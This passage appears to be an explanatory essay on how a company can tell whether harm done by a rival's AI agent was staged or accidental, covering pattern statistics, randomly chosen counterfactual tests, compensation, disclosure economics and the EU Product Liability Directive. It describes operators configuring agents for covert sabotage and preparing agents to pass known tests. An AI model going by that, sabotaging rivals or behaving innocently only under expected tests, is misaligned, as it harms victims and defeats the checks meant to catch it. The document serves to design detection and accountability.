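| 5 | 0.24% | 1% |

B can reach this conclusion even if every entry in A's log is true, but the conclusion depends on a fair list of accidents. If B counts only the floods that hit its own system, nearly all of them will have helped A, because A and B are rivals. The list also has to include accidents that cost A money and those that hit other companies, so B needs A's records or an investigator who has seen them.

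The calculation also assumes that the accidents are independent. If one unrepaired bug causes five floods, they are better described as one accident followed by four failures to fix the bug, and the 1% in the table would be the wrong figure. Those failures may also be damning, but as evidence of carelessness or indifference.

B's starting estimate matters even after a long run of favourable accidents. If B searches the records of hundreds of operators for suspicious patterns, and only 1% of those operators stage accidents, then an operator with five favourable accidents in a row still has a 29% chance of being honest, because some honest operators will have had such a run by luck.

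Pattern evidence is weakest against an operator that rarely cheats. If A stages one accident in ten, the share of accidents that favour A rises only from 30% to 36%. B would need about 470 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and few pairs of companies will ever have that many.

### Tests that A can't prepare for

An operator that knows which counterfactual tests an examiner will run can adjust its agent to pass them. The examiner should therefore choose the tests after the harm, when A has already deposited fingerprints of the agent's code and instructions. A and B can still agree beforehand on the number of tests, the pass mark and a long list of facts that an examiner may change. The examiner can then select from that list using a random number that a third party publishes after the incident.

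If the list has 1,000 changes and A has prepared its agent for 900 of them, the chance that 20 random tests all fall within those 900 is about 12%. To pass reliably, A would have to prepare the agent for nearly every change, and an agent that behaves innocently in nearly every situation is not much use for sabotage.

These tests examine only the agent, so they don't address the conduct of the staff who left a fault unrepaired in March. The agent in that case would pass all 1,000 tests.

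### Payment whatever the intent

B can also separate compensation from retaliation, which people often conflate in disputes. A owes compensation for the lost hour whether or not it meant to cause the loss, but the ban, or any other retaliation, depends on intent. B then gets paid without waiting for anyone to determine A's motives. The contract should state that paying is not an admission of wrongdoing, or an honest A may refuse to pay for fear of looking guilty.

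Earlier figures show how far each reply reduces the profit from staging. A gains €20,000 from the outage and values B's future business at €100,000. Suppose B's ordinary check passes 90% of accidents that A staged through its agent's settings, and every accident that comes from an unrepaired fault. A's expected profit from one staged accident is then:

| B's reply | Staged through the agent's settings | Unrepaired fault |
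|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check only | €10,000 | €20,000 |
| Tests chosen after the harm | −€68,000 | €20,000 |
| Ordinary check and €15,000 compensation | −€5,000 | €5,000 |
| Judging the pattern, if B leaves after the third accident | −€80,000 for the third | −€80,000 for the third |

Judging accidents by their pattern still lets an operator profit from the first two, so a careful operator will stop after two. Compensation is the only response discussed here that reduces the gain from a first accident that nobody can tell was staged. But removing the whole gain may require a payment larger than B's loss, which would tempt B to provoke A's agent, for example by slowing down its answers. Paying the excess to a third party, such as a fund for investigations, would avoid that.

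### Silence when proof is free

A may also refuse to offer evidence. In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom each explained what B should conclude from a refusal, and economists call the result unravelling. Suppose every operator has a log, B knows this, showing it costs nothing, and nobody can fake one. The operator with the most convincing log will show it, because B would otherwise lump it together with the rest. The second most convincing log is then the best one still hidden, so its owner has the same reason to show it. This continues until only the worst log remains hidden. If logs simply prove either innocence or guilt, every innocent operator shows its log, and B can conclude that any operator who refuses is guilty.

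Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about information that would cost their firms nothing to reveal. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, summarise his answer: outsiders can't be sure a manager has the information, and a manager who doesn't have it can't prove that. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be taken for one who has no information.

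For B, the uninformed manager is an operator whose log was lost. Suppose innocent operators always disclose a log that survives and guilty ones never do. If 95% of logs survive, silence comes from 5% of the innocent and all of the guilty:

probability of accident after silence = (0.7 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3) = 0.035 ÷ 0.335 ≈ 10%

| Logs that survive | B's estimate for accident after silence |
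|---|---|
| All | 0% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 50% | 54% |
| None | 70% |

If half the logs survive and B excuses any harm that was more likely than not an accident, B will excuse everyone who stays silent. Out of 1,000 harms, the silent operators would be 350 innocent ones and all 300 guilty ones. If 95% of logs survive, only 35 innocent operators are silent, so B can refuse to excuse silence while denying far fewer innocent operators an excuse. A duty to keep logs therefore helps B even if B never reads most of them, because it leaves few innocent operators without logs for guilty ones to be mistaken for.

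The duty should carry its own penalty for a missing log, whatever the reason, since B usually can't tell whether A lost the log or destroyed it. Regular deposits help too, because A can then no longer claim that it never had a log.

Timing can also reveal that an operator withheld evidence. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) suggests that managers may have been withholding information if, after investors learn bad news from another source, the managers produce facts showing that the news isn't as bad as feared. If A says its log is gone, but produces it the day after another supplier reports a similar flood, B has reason to think that A had it all along. The log may still be genuine, and its fingerprints can show whether it is.

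### When disclosure has a price

Innocent operators may also keep quiet because a log reveals prices or customers, or because an examination is expensive. Suppose a convincing file is worth up to €100,000 to its owner, depending on how good it is, with every value equally likely, and disclosure costs €10,000. Let s be the value B assigns to an undisclosed file. An operator stays silent if its file is worth less than s + €10,000, so the hidden files are worth (s + €10,000) ÷ 2 on average. If B judges silence correctly, this average equals s, which makes s €10,000. The 20% of operators with files worth less than €20,000 therefore stay silent, and the other 80% disclose. If disclosure cost €30,000, 60% would stay silent.

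Bertomeu and colleagues combine this with Dye's explanation by treating the cost of disclosure as random and known only to the sender. A lost log is then an infinite cost. B sees only that A is silent and has to average over all the possible reasons. If 95% of logs survive, and a fifth of innocent operators with surviving logs have secrets too valuable to reveal, B puts the chance that a silent A is innocent at 36%. It would be 10% if no innocent operators had such secrets.

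They also show that a cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure. If very bad cases are common enough, observers will think so poorly of a silent operator that even one with a mediocre file will accept the cost of disclosing. But in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the sender can hide the age of its information, and any positive cost of certifying that age rules out full disclosure.

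Careless operators have a different reason to stay silent, because a log that proves the harm was an accident may also prove negligence. The classic argument assumes that the better senders want to stand out. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies settings where they may prefer to stay mixed in with others, and finds outcomes that range from full disclosure to none. Separating payment from intent helps here as well, because if A owes the compensation anyway, it has less to lose by disclosing a log that shows carelessness.

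Fear of being caught can turn silence from a bad sign into a good one. In *No news is good news* (2016), managers disclose bad news early to head off lawsuits, so investors take silence as a good sign. Something similar might happen between A and B if the contract punished a concealed fault far more severely than a confessed one. Operators with damaging logs would then tend to disclose them, and silence would suggest that A had nothing serious to confess.

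### True summaries and yes-or-no decisions

Unravelling also requires the receiver to respond to every small improvement in the evidence, but B often has only two options, to lift the ban or keep it. A strong sender may then have no reason to separate itself from weaker ones, as Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, which studies messages that must contain the truth but need not contain the whole truth.

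*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example about a seller that carries over to logs. In the log version, each log has a score from 0 to 100 for how well it supports the accident claim, all scores are equally likely, and B lifts the ban if it expects a score of at least 75. Every operator with a score of 50 or more can send the same true summary, "our log scores at least 50". The average score among these operators is 75, so B lifts the ban for all of them, and an operator with a score of 90 gains nothing by proving more. Half of the operators who send this summary scored below 75, and B would have kept the ban on them if it had read their full logs.

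B can stop this by insisting on the full log, or by announcing that it will treat any summary as the worst log consistent with it. Either policy makes full disclosure an equilibrium again. A graded penalty would also help. If B cuts A's traffic limit in proportion to how much doubt B still has, an operator at 90 has a reason to distinguish itself from one at 50.

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) notes that when senders can certify only part of the truth, models usually have many equilibria, and which one arises depends on how the receiver would interpret messages that nobody sends. A and B can reduce this uncertainty by specifying in their contract how B will interpret a refusal, a partial log and a summary.

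### The European rule on refusal

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies much the same logic in court. It covers software, including AI systems, and imposes strict liability. A claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault, so compensation is already independent of intent.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can act to keep trade secrets confidential. If the defendant fails to disclose, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, which the defendant can try to rebut. The claimant may also have to disclose evidence, which would cover records like B's slow answers.

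The presumption covers only whether there was a defect, not whether anyone intended the harm. It also has a gap that Dye's argument would predict. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so on its wording a company that never kept a log has nothing to withhold. A claimant who faces excessive difficulties because of technical complexity can still get a presumption by showing that a defect is likely, but that is harder than pointing to a refusal to disclose evidence.

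B couldn't use the directive, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive might help a customer whose personal files A's agent had destroyed.

*Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), the German parliament's account of an April hearing, reports that the law professor Gerhard Wagner expected defendants with good evidence to have a reason to show it before any lawsuit, to deter hopeless claims. Such early disclosure is the first step of unravelling. The law firm CMS sees a risk that the presumption may tempt manufacturers to disclose enormous amounts of material. Courts can respond by ordering them to present it in an accessible form.

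Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, for products that reach the market after 8 December. Progress was uneven:

- Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other states had drafts.
- Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).
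- Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found in early November that 13 states, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.
- Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December that it had not yet published a draft.

The German act goes further than the directive by letting courts order third parties, including software and service providers, to disclose evidence. A claimant could therefore seek an AI agent's reasoning trace from the vendor that hosts the model. The vendor can refuse to protect its trade secrets, and its refusal creates no presumption against the defendant. The act also allows an expert to examine material such as source code and training data without the opposing party seeing it, at least initially. A&O Shearman traces this procedure to patent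 disputes.

### Operators that can't afford proof

Treating silence as guilt is hardest on small operators. Suppose a two-person firm runs a purchasing agent, its dealings with B are worth €5,000, and an outside examination costs €8,000. The firm will accept the ban even if it is innocent. If 40% of honest small operators with surviving logs are in this position, and 95% of logs survive, B would put the chance of an accident at about 50% when a small operator stays silent, compared with 10% when a large company does.

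If B makes allowances for small operators, the guilty ones will escape, and a large operator might run its agent through a small subsidiary. If B makes none, it will cut off honest small firms because they can't afford proof. Making proof cheaper would avoid both problems. Keeping a tamper-evident log costs very little, and vendors could include one with every agent they host, so small customers wouldn't have to build their own. The examination is expensive, but B could pay for it and recover the money if the claim turns out to be false. Innocent operators would then have little reason to stay silent.

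The law offers small firms only limited relief. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to reclaim damages from that firm, but this doesn't affect what the injured person can claim or what a court can order the small firm to disclose. In Germany, the upper house proposed protection for repair and maintenance businesses and an explicit ban on fishing expeditions, but the Bundestag adopted neither. Small defendants must rely mainly on the requirement that disclosure be proportionate.

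A and B can write the same requirement into a contract by tying the evidence B may demand to the size of the loss. For €500 of lost bookings, B's own server records, a few opened log entries and prompt payment should be enough. An €8,000 examination makes sense only when the loss is much larger or the accidents keep happening.
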